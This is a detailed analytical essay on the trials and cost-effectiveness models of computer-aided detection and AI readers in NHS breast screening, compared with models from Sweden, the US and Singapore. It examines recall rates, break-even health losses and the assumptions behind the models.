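The NHS looked for evidence before it bought any CAD software. According to the summary of NHS Cancer Screening Programmes' *Computer Aided Detection in Mammography* (2001), a working party considered in 2001 what research CAD would need before it could enter the programme. The NHS also commissioned a health technology assessment, in which fifty experienced readers went through 180 cases with and without CAD. A second experiment used 44 cancers that radiologists had previously missed. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) reported no significant gain in accuracy in either experiment. They calculated that the software's marks increased costs, and wrote that the case for CAD in the NHS programme "is not made here".

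Paul Taylor, who directed these studies, accepted that their conditions were not realistic. A third of the 180 cases showed cancer, compared with about 1% in ordinary screening. Taylor's next study, at a London hospital, used 6,111 mammograms from women attending screening. CAD accounted for only about one of the 62 cancers found. By October 2005, none of the NHS's 97 screening units used the software, according to AuntMinnie's *Jury is still out on U.K. CAD utilization* (2005).

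Gilbert and the Manchester researcher Susan Astley got a more encouraging result from the first CADET trial (Computer Aided Detection Evaluation Trial), which the NHS programme helped to fund. Single readers using CAD reread mammograms from 1996 and found more cancers than the original pairs of readers had, but they also recalled more women. Nobody's care depended on these readings, so Gilbert called for a trial on women attending for screening, as Diagnostic Imaging's *Screening remains ultimate hurdle breast CAD* reports.

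### The CADET II trial

That trial ran from September 2006 to August 2007 in Manchester, Nottingham and Warwickshire. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, to one reader with CAD, or to both. The main results come from the 28,204 women whose mammograms were read both ways, so differences between groups of women cannot explain them.

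| | Double reading | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.06 | 7.02 |
| Women recalled | 947 (3.4%) | 1,100 (3.9%) |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

In the trial, one reader with CAD found practically as many cancers as two readers but recalled 153 more women, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In a programme that screened 1.7 million women a year, that would mean about 9,000 extra recalls. Double reading had an advantage on recall because a third reader settled disagreements and could overrule an unnecessary recall. Gilbert told AuntMinnie (2008) that units using CAD should have a similar step.

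Both sensitivity figures are too high because the researchers did not yet have complete data on interval cancers. They argued that both methods had missed the same ones, which would leave the gap between the methods unchanged. The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but not always in the same women. If at least one method found each of the 227 cancers, both found 170, double reading alone found 29, and the reader with CAD alone found 28. Switching to CAD would therefore have changed which women got an early diagnosis.

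Duffy overstated the result of CADET II by saying it showed "for certain" that CAD was as good as standard practice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.4 percentage points worse with CAD to 6.5 points better. At the unfavourable end, a national switch to CAD would have meant about 1,000 more missed cancers a year. In each of four other controlled comparisons, readers found fewer cancers with CAD than with double reading, by about 6% to 15%, although some of the comparisons were very small. Chersevani, Ciatto and colleagues, the Italian experts who collected these comparisons in *CADEAT*, thought CADET II probably had the soundest design of the five, but still judged the evidence insufficient to recommend replacing the second reader.

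### What the second reader's time was worth

Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, used the trial to work out whether CAD would save the NHS money. Gilbert was one of the co-authors. Because the trial had shown no significant difference in detection, their main analysis treated the two methods as equally good at finding cancer and compared only costs:

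Extra cost of CAD = equipment + maintenance + training + (extra recalls × cost of assessing each woman) − reading time saved

An hour of reading cost £71.35, an average across radiologists and the lower-paid radiographers and breast clinicians who did nearly half of the work. One reading took 58.5 seconds, so dropping the second reader saved £1,176 per 1,000 women. But a unit had to buy CAD workstations, which the researchers expected to last seven years, and pay for upgrades and a maintenance contract. Each reader also needed four days of training, which cost 2p per woman when spread over several years of mammograms.

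The remaining cost was assessing the women who were recalled. Most have an ultrasound, many have another mammogram, and about a third have a needle biopsy, so the average visit cost £153. For every 1,000 women, CAD led to 5 more recalls, which added £764.

| Cost of CAD compared with double reading, per 1,000 women | Large unit (30,000–40,000 women a year) | Average unit (20,000–30,000) | Small unit (5,000–20,000) |
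|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | −£1,176 | −£1,176 | −£1,176 |
| Equipment and upgrades | £475 | £496 | £764 |
| Maintenance | £144 | £148 | £217 |
| Training | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| *Balance before recalls* | *−£537* | *−£512* | *−£175* |
| Assessing extra recalls | £764 | £764 | £764 |
| **Total** | **£227** | **£253** | **£590** |

(The totals include small rounding differences. The published table gives £717 for assessment in small units, but the text and the total both require £764.)

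Without the cost of the extra recalls, CAD would have saved money in units of every size, but that cost exceeded the savings. To break even, a large unit would have had to limit the increase to about 3.5 recalls per 1,000 women, and a small unit to about 1. Small units did worst because they spread the price of their workstations over fewer women.

### Which assumptions reversed the result

Guerriero and colleagues changed their assumptions one at a time, and several changes made CAD cheaper than double reading. A minus sign in the table means CAD saves money.

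| Assumption, per 1,000 women | Large unit | Average unit | Small unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | £227 | £253 | £590 |
| 3 extra recalls instead of 5 | −£76 | −£52 | £284 |
| 8 extra recalls instead of 5 | £685 | £711 | £1,047 |
| £75 per assessment instead of £153 | −£186 | −£161 | £176 |
| 90 seconds per reading | −£402 | −£380 | −£43 |
| 30 seconds per reading | £800 | £825 | £1,162 |
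| All readers are radiologists | −£320 | −£295 | −£41 |
| No readers are radiologists | £849 | £875 | £1,212 |

The margins were thin, and in a large unit CAD would have broken even had each reading taken about 70 seconds instead of 58.5. Staffing mattered as much, because CAD saved more by replacing a radiologist than by replacing a radiographer. The NHS was already addressing its shortage by training radiographers to read mammograms, which made a second human reader cheaper and easier to find.

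When the researchers varied many inputs at once in 1,000 simulations, CAD was cost-effective in only 8% of them for large units, 7% for average units and 4% for small ones. But the simulations reflected uncertainty only about the costs in the model, which left out, for instance, the cost of settling disagreements. Including it would have added to the cost of double reading too, but probably wouldn't have changed the result. If a third reading took as long as the others, about a fifth of all mammograms would have needed one to close the gap in a large unit. The researchers also assumed that a person reads just as fast with the software's marks as without them, which favoured CAD. A slowdown of 10% would have added about £118 per 1,000 women.

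Gilbert's team also reported the opposite result from the same trial. According to AuntMinnie's *UK study finds mammo CAD can save money*, they calculated that CAD would save $4,759 per 1,000 women in large units and $4,163 in small ones. Even at two dollars to the pound, the saving in large units is more than the £2,350 that Guerriero and colleagues estimated as the entire cost of double reading. Gilbert's team must therefore have valued readers' time more highly or counted savings that Guerriero's 2011 paper omitted. Both analyses used the same evidence about patients, the trial's detection and recall rates.

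A more basic objection is that Guerriero and colleagues valued a reader's hour at what the NHS paid its staff. If there weren't enough readers, and the programme would have used a spare hour to invite women who were otherwise waiting, the hour was worth more than that. CAD would have broken even in a large unit if an hour had been valued at £85 instead of £71.35. CAD looks better when only staff time is counted. It saved about 16 hours of reading per 1,000 women and caused five extra assessment visits, each of which would have to take more than three staff hours to use up the gain.

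### Needless recall as a cost and as a harm

An unnecessary recall does a woman some harm, and it entered the calculation because it also takes up £153 worth of a clinic's time. In this case the economic test was stricter than the programme's own limits on recall, which Diagnostic Imaging gives as 7.5% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones. One of the cost model's authors told HealthManagement (2011) that the 3.9% recalled with CAD was within British and European limits. CAD would therefore have passed a check against those limits alone.

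In the economic test, however, the researchers valued each recall only at the price of the clinic visit. When they lowered that price to £75, CAD saved money in large and average units, although the same number of healthy women still came back for tests. The NHS's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024) warns that high recall rates cause "unnecessary anxiety". Guerriero and colleagues also mention anxiety, but as a possible cause of more healthcare costs.

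A calculation in QALYs could have counted the anxiety as a loss of health. Suppose the distress of a needless recall is equivalent to losing two days of full health, or about 0.0055 QALYs. At £20,000 per QALY, that is £110 for each recall and £550 for the five extra recalls per 1,000 women. Adding this £550 would more than triple CAD's disadvantage in a large unit. It would also turn CAD's £320 saving in a large unit staffed only by radiologists into a loss. The two days are an assumption, but even a modest allowance for distress can outweigh the cost differences in this model.

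If only screening costs are counted, a missed cancer saves the programme £153, because the woman has no assessment. The main analysis avoided treating this saving as a benefit only by assuming that both methods found the same number of cancers. In the simulations, the researchers valued each detected cancer at amounts from £0 to £50,000. This value made almost no difference to the result because the two methods found almost the same number of cancers on average, although the trial could not rule out a real loss of detection.

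Guerriero and colleagues measured cost per cancer detected, which also counts every cancer as a gain. *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that about 19% of the cancers found by screening are overdiagnosed. If CAD had found more of these and fewer dangerous ones, the cost per cancer detected would have looked the same. CADET II offers some reassurance, since the tumours that only one method found did not differ significantly in their characteristics. But there were only 57 of them, and the researchers did not measure deaths. The UK National Screening Committee's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* now requires a fresh evaluation of benefits and harms if a new test finds a different range of disease from the existing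 one.

### Why the NHS kept two readers

The NHS did not replace the second reader with CAD. Guerriero and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the programme had not introduced CAD for single readers, and in 2022 Freeman and colleagues still described two people reading each mammogram. The reasons have to be inferred from what people in and around the programme said.

The 2011 cost model cannot have been the original reason. In 2005 Julietta Patnick, who directed the NHS cancer screening programmes, told AuntMinnie that any decision would need to account for slower reading and the cost of extra recalls. A British screening unit explained in HealthManagement (2007) that it had no CAD on its digital system because of doubt about its benefits over double reading. CADET II resolved part of that doubt in 2008, but earlier research conflicted with it. Guerriero and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which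 adding CAD to a single reader increased recalls without reliably finding more cancers, whereas adding a second person did find more.

CAD also faced practical obstacles. The author whom HealthManagement interviewed in 2011 said radiologists were unconvinced mainly because CAD put one or two false marks on each woman's set of images, which they found distracting. CAD was also difficult to introduce because many units still used film, and there was less need for it as more radiologists and radiographers trained to read mammograms.

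The cost model may have strengthened this reluctance. But based on the figure for an average unit, CAD would have added only about £430,000 a year to the cost of screening 1.7 million women. That seems too little, by itself, to have made the NHS reject software that its readers trusted and that could relieve a staff shortage.

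## How a saving can outweigh possible harm in the calculation

CAD failed the British economic test because the extra recalls cost more than the reading time it saved. A newer AI reader can pass the same kind of test. In their 2026 model of the NHS programme, Hill and Roadevin found that replacing both human readers with AI was the most cost-effective way to read mammograms, and they put the probability of that result at 100%. They were much less certain whether the change would improve or harm women's health.

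### Four ways to read a mammogram

Hill and Roadevin simulated the lives of 100,000 women from their first invitation at age 50 until death. About 9% of the women develop breast cancer between 50 and 74. Each cancer grows for some time without symptoms, while a mammogram can reveal it. If the readers miss it, or the woman doesn't attend, it is found later and tends to be more advanced, which lowers her chance of survival. The researchers reduced quality of life for cancer, its treatment and false alarms. They also discounted future costs and QALYs by 3.5% a year, as NICE requires, so later effects count for less.

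They ran the simulation 2,000 times, each time drawing new values for uncertain inputs such as the readers' accuracy and the cost of treatment. The table shows their main results at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY.

| | QALYs per woman, against two humans | Cost per woman, against two humans | Net monetary benefit per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans (current practice) | – | – | £284,158 | 1,545 |
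| One human plus AI | +0.00019 | −£31.07 | £284,193 | 1,506 |
| Two humans plus AI | +0.00023 | +£72.79 | £284,090 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | +0.00009 | −£159.55 | £284,319 | 1,535 |

Two humans plus AI produces the best health outcomes and the fewest deaths, but ranks last on the economic test. It costs £317,423 for each QALY gained over current practice, nearly 16 times the threshold. Compared with one human plus AI, it prevents 15 more deaths per 100,000 women and costs about £10.4 million more, or almost £700,000 per death prevented. AI alone ranks first there, although 44 more women per 100,000 die of breast cancer than with two humans plus AI.

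### Ten times the worst case

The calculation values AI alone at about £161 more per woman than current practice. Of that, £159.55 is money saved and only £1.80 is the value of the health gain (0.00009 QALYs at £20,000 each). The average gain is equivalent to 47 minutes of full health per woman, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs (nearly seven hours) to a gain of 0.00094 (about eight hours). Hill and Roadevin therefore cannot tell whether women's health would be better or worse.

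They can still be certain about the economic result, because the saving would outweigh a much larger loss. The break-even health loss is the QALY loss at which the saving no longer makes an option pass:

Break-even health loss = saving ÷ threshold = £159.55 ÷ £20,000 ≈ 0.008 QALYs

AI alone would have to cause a loss of about three days of full health to cancel its saving, ten times the loss at the worst end of the interval. At that worst end, the lost health would be worth £15.40 in the economic test, and AI alone would still be £144 ahead. A loss that small would cancel the saving only if the threshold exceeded £200,000 per QALY.

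For one human plus AI, the published intervals for QALYs and cost are entirely favourable, yet when the researchers excluded AI alone, this option was the best of the remaining three in only 88% of runs. Its intervals therefore can't show the full spread of the runs, and probably show how precisely the researchers know the average. The same could be true of the interval for AI alone. The 100% figure is firmer evidence than the intervals that health losses in the simulation almost never came near the break-even point. At a threshold of £30,000, AI alone was still best in 99.9% of runs.

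### A break-even loss larger than the benefit of screening

Whether 0.008 QALYs is a large loss depends on how much health breast screening produces. Pharoah, Sewell and colleagues (2013), in *Cost effectiveness of the NHS breast screening programme*, modelled 364,500 women invited for screening between the ages of 50 and 70 and the same number who were never invited. They estimated that screening prevented 1,521 deaths from breast cancer and led to 2,722 overdiagnosed cancers. After allowing for the lower quality of life of women living with a diagnosis, they put the gain at 2,040 QALYs, or about 0.0056 per woman invited.

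That gain is smaller than the break-even loss. If the software cleared every mammogram and so found no cancers, each woman would, on this estimate, lose the whole 0.0056 QALYs, worth £112 in the economic test. The saving of £159.55 would be larger, so the software would still pass the test against two human readers. Evidence about the AI's accuracy therefore has almost no influence on whether it passes.

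The comparison combines two models built 13 years apart, and the benefit of screening is very uncertain. In the middle half of the runs by Pharoah and colleagues, the programme gained between 0.0023 and 0.0082 QALYs per woman, and the top of that range is slightly above the break-even loss. In 12% of runs, screening did more harm than good. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* found a net benefit for Norway in every scenario it reports, but the largest estimate was three times the smallest. A model of urban China, *Cost–effectiveness of risk-based breast cancer screening programme, China*, puts the gain from screening every three years at 0.0127 QALYs per woman. Even with a gain that large, AI could eliminate more than half of the benefit and still pass the cost-effectiveness test, though the figure is only a rough guide because China's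 cancer rates and treatment differ from Britain's.

This happens partly because the programme itself only just passes or fails the cost-effectiveness test. Pharoah and colleagues put its cost at £20,800 per QALY gained, slightly above the lower threshold. If a screening programme is barely worth its cost, almost any large saving will look worthwhile, however it affects the quality of the reading. Adding "no screening" as a fifth option would show that a useless reader is not worth using, because closing the programme would produce the same health outcomes and also save the cost of the mammograms. Hill and Roadevin acknowledge that a full evaluation would include this option, but they did not build their model to simulate it.

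### What the saving could buy for other patients

Economists can offer a strong defence of AI alone against the charge that it sacrifices women for money. Per 100,000 women, it loses about 10 QALYs and saves about £12.8 million compared with one human plus AI. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, that money would buy about 640. Keeping the human reader would then protect 10 QALYs among women invited for screening but forgo 640 among other patients, whose health matters just as much even though nobody can identify them.

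With AI alone, 29 more women per 100,000 die of breast cancer than with one human plus AI, yet the calculated loss is only 10 QALYs, or about four months of full health per death. Discounting shrinks the figure, since many of these deaths happen decades after the first invitation. Women whose cancer is found early also spend more years living with a diagnosis, which lowers their quality of life. But a larger loss per death wouldn't change the economists' conclusion. In the model by Pharoah and colleagues, each death prevented added about 4.5 discounted years of life, before any allowance for quality. At that rate, the 29 deaths would mean losing about 130 years of life, still far fewer than the 640 QALYs.

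Some people object that taking care away is worse than declining to add it. Griffin, Fusco and colleagues (2020) use the lung drug pirfenidone to examine this objection in *Does Health Technology Assessment guidance give adequate consideration to decisions*, a study funded by NICE. When NICE reviewed the drug, its cost per QALY was about the same in mild and moderate disease. The committee refused to extend it to mild disease but kept it for moderate disease, where the NHS already provided it, because members felt that withdrawal "would be unfair". Griffin and colleagues calculate that, at a cost of £24,000 per QALY and a threshold of £20,000, other patients lost 1.2 QALYs for each QALY the drug gave its patients.

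They also point out that if losses need a different threshold from gains, the decision depends on which option analysts label as existing practice. Suppose AI alone were already the standard for reading mammograms and someone proposed adding a human reader. The reader would cost £128 per woman and add 0.0001 QALYs, or about £1.3 million per QALY. A NICE committee would not normally approve that, even though the two options and the health at stake would be the same as when the human reader is existing practice.

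Dowie, Kaltoft and colleagues (2015) argue on ethical grounds in *Caveat emptor NICE* that people who don't yet know which illnesses they will have should want one rule applied to every illness, since that gives them the most health on average. They add that future patients have no special claim to a treatment merely because earlier patients received it. Some economists would set a higher threshold for losses because psychological studies find that people demand more money to accept a loss than they would pay for an equal gain. Dowie and colleagues reject this as a basis for public policy. The dispute doesn't change the result for AI alone, because doubling the threshold to £40,000 would halve the break-even loss to 0.004 QALYs, which is still five times the loss at the worst end of the interval.

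NICE's committees have accepted such trade-offs for years. In *NICE Decisions in the Southwest Quadrant*, Maervoet, Ettinger and Poirrier found 24 technology appraisals in which the new product was cheaper and less effective than a comparator for at least some patients. Committees generally recommended these products if they saved more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY lost, and asked for larger savings when the evidence was less certain. The model's saving of £1.3 million per QALY lost would satisfy even a very cautious committee if its members believed the estimate.

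### Whether the money exists

The argument fails if the saving never becomes care for someone else. Dowie and colleagues answer that NICE faces the same uncertainty when it approves an expensive product, because it doesn't know which care the NHS will cut to pay for it. How much health the money produces is uncertain in both cases, but a hospital that buys an expensive drug has to find the money. When radiologists have fewer mammograms to read, the hospital still pays the same salaries, so it saves nothing until someone leaves, works fewer hours or takes on other work.

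A rough calculation shows how much of the saving comes from salaries. Hill and Roadevin priced each human reading at £25.11. They priced the AI at £5.91 per mammogram, made up of £2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for computing, governance and staff oversight. Replacing two readers therefore saves £44.31 per mammogram. A woman gets seven invitations between 50 and 70. At the 66% attendance that Roadevin and Hill (2025) report for 2023 in *AI interventions in cancer screening*, and after discounting, the saving on reading comes to about £154, close to the model's total of £159.55. (The same calculation for one human plus AI gives £67, about twice the model's figure, perhaps because disagreements need another reading and the extra cancers need follow-up.)

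The price of £25.11 per reading is about 21 times the £1.18 found in the earlier CADET II cost study, where one reading took about a minute. Inflation since then explains only a little of the difference. At the average radiologist's salary of £113,962 that Hill and Roadevin used, £25 would pay for roughly 20 minutes' work. At £25.11 per reading, reading all of England's 1.95 million mammograms twice would cost about £98 million a year, nearly half of what the screening programme spent in 2024/25. The figure would make more sense if it included a share of the cost of readers' other duties, but the NHS would still have to pay for any of those duties that AI didn't take over.

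The price assumed for a human reading matters more than any evidence about accuracy. If a reading costs less than about £3, replacing two readings doesn't cover the cost of the AI. The table repeats the rough calculation at different prices. It leaves out savings from fewer recalls, which would raise every figure a little.

| Price of one human reading | Saving on reading, per woman invited | Break-even health loss |
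|---|---|---|
| £25.11 (Hill and Roadevin) | £154 | 0.0077 QALYs |
| £10 | £49 | 0.0025 QALYs |
| £5 | £14 | 0.0007 QALYs |
| £1.18 (CADET II) | None: AI costs £12 more | None |

At £5 per human reading, the break-even loss is about the same as the worst end of the interval for AI alone, so safety evidence could begin to determine the result. Hill and Roadevin found in their one-way tests that doubling the price of the AI left the ranking unchanged, but they don't report a test with a much cheaper human reading.

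If the saving is real, AI alone beats one human plus AI on the model's health estimates even if only 2% of the money reaches patients, because AI alone loses 10 QALYs and the full saving could buy 640. The margin is smaller if those estimates are wrong. If only a tenth of the £159.55 were spent on other care, the break-even loss against current practice would fall to 0.0008 QALYs, again about the worst end of the interval.

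The hospital that ran the Swedish trial behind the model has used AI with one radiologist since June 2023, and Karolinska Institutet (2023) reports that its radiologists now have more time for breast cancer patients. The released time went into care and did not produce a cash saving that the hospital could use for other diseases. How much health it produced depends on what those patients would otherwise have missed. The model could also understate the benefit if, as with CAD, an hour of a scarce reader's time is worth more than the NHS pays for it. EEPRU's *Theme 4*, a research programme in applied economic evaluation, describes a project that would extend Hill's modelling to the effects of AI on workforce capacity.

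Before they published the model, Roadevin and Hill wrote that AI could clearly save resources but that nobody had yet confirmed it would save money. They wanted any savings to go towards encouraging screening among women who don't attend, who tend to be poorer and have their cancers found later. They also argued that findings in favour of AI "should not be acted upon by decision makers" until analysts had compared AI with other uses of the screening budget, such as efforts to raise attendance. Their 2026 model compares AI only with other ways of reading the same mammograms.

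### How the Swedish trial tested AI alone

The accuracy figures in the model come from ScreenTrustCAD, which ran at one Stockholm hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. The study, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), included 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI reader, Insight MMG by the South Korean company Lunit, each assessed every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it, with access to the AI's score and the areas it had marked, and decided whether to recall the woman.

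No woman in the trial depended on AI alone. The researchers calculated the result for AI alone afterwards by counting only the women the AI had flagged.

| | Two radiologists | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 4,104 | 3,162 |
| Recalled after radiologists' discussion | 1,629 | 861 |
| Recalled, no cancer found | 1,379 | 615 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 246 |
| Invasive cancers found | 195 | 187 |

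The large fall in recalls would spare many healthy women a worrying visit, but radiologists produced much of it by dismissing 2,301 of the 3,162 mammograms that the AI flagged. If the hospital had recalled every woman the AI flagged, it would have recalled 5.7% of those screened, nearly twice the 2.9% recalled under double reading. "AI alone" therefore means that software does the first reading and two doctors check only the mammograms it flags. Hill and Roadevin describe the option as full replacement of both human readers, and they do not say in their article how much they allowed for the doctors' discussions.

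When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the radiologists discussing it also knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong, which they would not know if AI read alone. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the AI's flag, so the trial probably understates how many cancers AI can find. By the same reasoning, it may overstate the fall in recalls, because radiologists without two reassuring opinions would probably call more women back.

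AI alone found four fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from 7% fewer cancers to 4% more. The researchers had decided in advance to call a method "non-inferior" if they could rule out a loss of more than 15%. They chose that margin because the least sensitive quarter of radiologists in an earlier study had been 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. The two methods also found some cancers in different women. Of the 269 cancers found in the trial, both methods found 227, the AI found 19 that both radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 23 that the AI missed.

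These results make the model's health gain puzzling. In the trial, AI alone found slightly fewer cancers than two radiologists, but in the model it finds slightly more, 4,698 against 4,621 per 100,000 women. Applying the trial's overall ratio would give about 4,550. Hill and Roadevin applied the trial's relative changes in accuracy separately to groups of British women, divided by age and breast density. This could turn a small loss into a small gain if the AI did better in groups that are more common in Britain than in the trial. For instance, a third of the women in the trial were under 50, and the NHS doesn't routinely invite women that young for screening. But the article doesn't give the figures for each group, so readers can't check this explanation. Fewer false alarms could account for some of the gain in QALYs, but not for the extra cancers found.

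The discrepancy hardly affects the economic result. Suppose AI alone found 7% fewer cancers and screening lost 7% of its benefit as a result. Using the estimate by Pharoah and colleagues, that would be a loss of 0.0004 QALYs per woman, worth about £8. A 15% loss, the most the trial's margin allowed, would be worth £17. Both losses are much smaller than the saving of £160.

### Uncertainty inside and outside the model

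NICE's *Assessing cost effectiveness*, part of an older manual for clinical guidelines, advises analysts to treat two kinds of uncertainty differently. When an input is imprecise, such as a sensitivity measured in a limited number of women, analysts run the model many times with different values, as Hill and Roadevin did. When the uncertainty is about the model's structure, such as how a disease develops after the trial ends, the manual advises them to change the assumption and see whether the result changes. The 100% probability means that AI alone came out best in practically every run. It covers only the first kind of uncertainty, because all 2,000 runs used the same structure.

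One shared assumption is that cancers found with AI have the same mix of stages as cancers found by people. The trial gives slight reason to doubt this, because AI alone found 8 fewer invasive cancers than two radiologists but 4 more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, the non-invasive kind that CAD also seemed to detect disproportionately. These numbers are too small to establish a real difference, and Dembrower and colleagues found no significant difference in the kinds of cancer detected. AI alone found 78 large or spreading tumours, and the radiologists found 77. The simulation, however, produced slightly fewer non-invasive cancers under AI alone than under double reading, the opposite of the trial's result.

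The same assumption holds overdiagnosis constant, as Hill and Roadevin acknowledge. Their results add up to 8,941 first cancers per 100,000 women under all four ways of reading. Finding more cancers at screening brings diagnoses forward but never adds any, so AI cannot cause extra overdiagnosis in any run. Pharoah and colleagues assumed that a diagnosis permanently lowers quality of life by a tenth, which means an overdiagnosed woman loses very roughly one QALY after discounting. At that rate, AI would have to add about 800 overdiagnosed cancers per 100,000 women to reach the break-even loss and reverse the result. Pharoah and colleagues estimated that the whole existing programme causes about 750. AI would have to double overdiagnosis, which seems unlikely, but a smaller increase could still harm hundreds of women without affecting which option passes.

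ScreenTrustCAD also cannot be used to compare interval cancers between reading methods, because every woman in the trial had three readers. Hill and Roadevin had to simulate these cancers from the accuracy figures. The trial took place in a Swedish programme that invites women every two years. The NHS invites them every three years, so a missed cancer has longer to grow before the next mammogram. The model includes the longer interval, but it assumes that the AI's relative accuracy is the same in the NHS as in Sweden.

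Some of the missing evidence might favour AI. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* describes a comparison of three AI systems with radiologists' original decisions. When the researchers counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months, the radiologists appeared to find 93% of them and clearly outperformed the AI systems. With 36 months of follow-up, the radiologists' figure fell to 54% and the AI systems were about as good. A short follow-up inflates the radiologists' figure because most of the cancers counted are ones a radiologist found. ScreenTrustCAD counted cancers diagnosed within three months, so the AI got no credit for flagging a cancer that radiologists dismissed because it was too early for them to recognise.

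The model also keeps the software's performance constant for decades, although in practice companies update their products and hospitals replace their X-ray machines. A screening programme also has to choose the score above which a mammogram counts as suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues set their cut-off using 6,625 older mammograms from two Stockholm hospitals, taken on the same make of machine as in the trial. They aimed for one radiologist plus AI to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, and in the trial the combination found 4% more. That error happened to favour the women, but they warn that programmes may have to reset the cut-off repeatedly and that there is no standard way to notice when performance drifts. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's system ran live at 12 NHS sites, its scores had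 shifted from those on stored images, so the cut-off needed resetting. Hill and Roadevin mention only the possibility that better software would make AI even more cost-effective. If an update made the software worse, the NHS would go on saving the same amount on readers, and the missed cancers would take months or years to appear.

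## Why AI mammography passes the test in some models and fails in others

In Hill and Roadevin's model, the same AI software in the same health service passed the economic test when it replaced a human reader but failed when it was added to two human readers. Analysts in other countries have also reached opposite conclusions about AI readers, partly because AI replaces paid work in some countries and only adds to it in others. They also assumed different prices and disagreed about whether the extra cancers AI finds would otherwise have made women ill.

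A short formula shows where these assumptions enter:

Extra cost per woman = AI fees − human reading replaced + change in follow-up tests + change in cancer treatment

The screening practice that AI is compared with limits how much human reading it can replace. Treatment costs also depend on which cancers AI finds. Finding dangerous tumours sooner helps women live longer and may reduce the cost of their treatment, but finding harmless ones adds treatment costs without benefiting anyone.

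### AI as an aid to a single reader

The recent model least favourable to AI is American. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (Andersen, Kunst and Richman, 2026) simulated 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74 with tomosynthesis, a type of mammogram that builds a layered picture of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. It compared tomosynthesis with and without an AI product called Saige-Dx. Because American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, the fee for AI was an added cost.

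AI improved accuracy in the simulation. Per 1,000 women, it prevented 49 false alarms and 2.1 missed cancers over their lifetimes, and 0.33 fewer women had advanced cancer at diagnosis. It also prevented 0.13 deaths, or one for every 7,700 women screened for 34 years. AI added 3.09 QALYs at an extra cost of $936,430, or $303,279 per QALY. In 98% of the simulations, it cost more than the threshold of $100,000 per QALY.

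Preventing deaths probably accounts for little of the 3.09 QALYs gained. In the model by Pharoah and colleagues, each death prevented adds about 4.5 discounted years of life. At that rate, preventing 0.13 deaths would add about 0.6 QALYs, so most of the gain presumably came from fewer false alarms and milder disease.

Andersen and colleagues concluded that AI was not cost-effective "at current pricing". According to a plain-language summary of the study, however, the reason was that AI found 21% more non-invasive cancers, many of which would never have harmed the woman but are expensive to treat. Both explanations may be right, but a lower fee would not reduce the cost of treating harmless disease. To pass at $100,000 per QALY, AI's total extra cost would have to fall by two-thirds, from about $52 to $17 for each of the 18 mammograms (ignoring discounting).

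### AI in place of a second reader

*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias et al., 2025) compared AI to double reading, the standard in Sweden. The model is based on Linköping University Hospital, where software called Transpara scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads those that score 7 or lower, about 70% of the total, and two radiologists read the rest. This saves 0.7 readings per mammogram. At €2.70 per reading, the hospital saves about €1.90 per mammogram, which is also the price of the AI licence.

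Lyth and colleagues estimated that AI would save money by lowering the cost of cancer treatment, although screening itself would cost slightly more. For 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74, the hospital would save €20,703 on reading mammograms and pay €20,840 for the software. With a few smaller items included, screening would cost €552 more than before. Cancer treatment would cost €59,872 less, leaving a total saving of €59,320, and the women would gain 10.8 QALYs. AI both improved health and saved money in 95% of the simulations.

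These figures also suggest that the comparator explains only part of the difference between the Swedish and American results. If one person had read each Swedish mammogram from the start, and AI had improved detection just as much, adding AI would have raised the cost of screening by about €21,000, but the saving on treatment would still have been nearly three times that. The Swedish result is so favourable mainly because of what it assumes about the extra cancers, and the results of a randomised trial have since cast doubt on that assumption.

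Singapore's programme also uses double reading. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared two consultant radiologists with one radiologist plus FxMammo, a local AI product, and with FxMammo alone. The model followed 10,000 simulated women from age 50 and assumed that 40% attended screening. Each human reading cost 17.50 Singapore dollars (SGD) and each AI reading SGD 5.

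| | Existing practice | What AI does | QALYs gained per 1,000 women | Extra cost per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Andersen and colleagues) | Usually one reader | Assists the reader | 3.1 | $936,430 |
| Sweden (Lyth and colleagues) | Two readers | Replaces the second reader for 70% of mammograms | 10.8 | −€59,320 |
| Singapore (Goh and colleagues) | Two readers | Replaces one reader | 1.6 | −SGD 31,609 |
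| Singapore (Goh and colleagues) | Two readers | Replaces both readers | 7.2 | SGD 134,981 |

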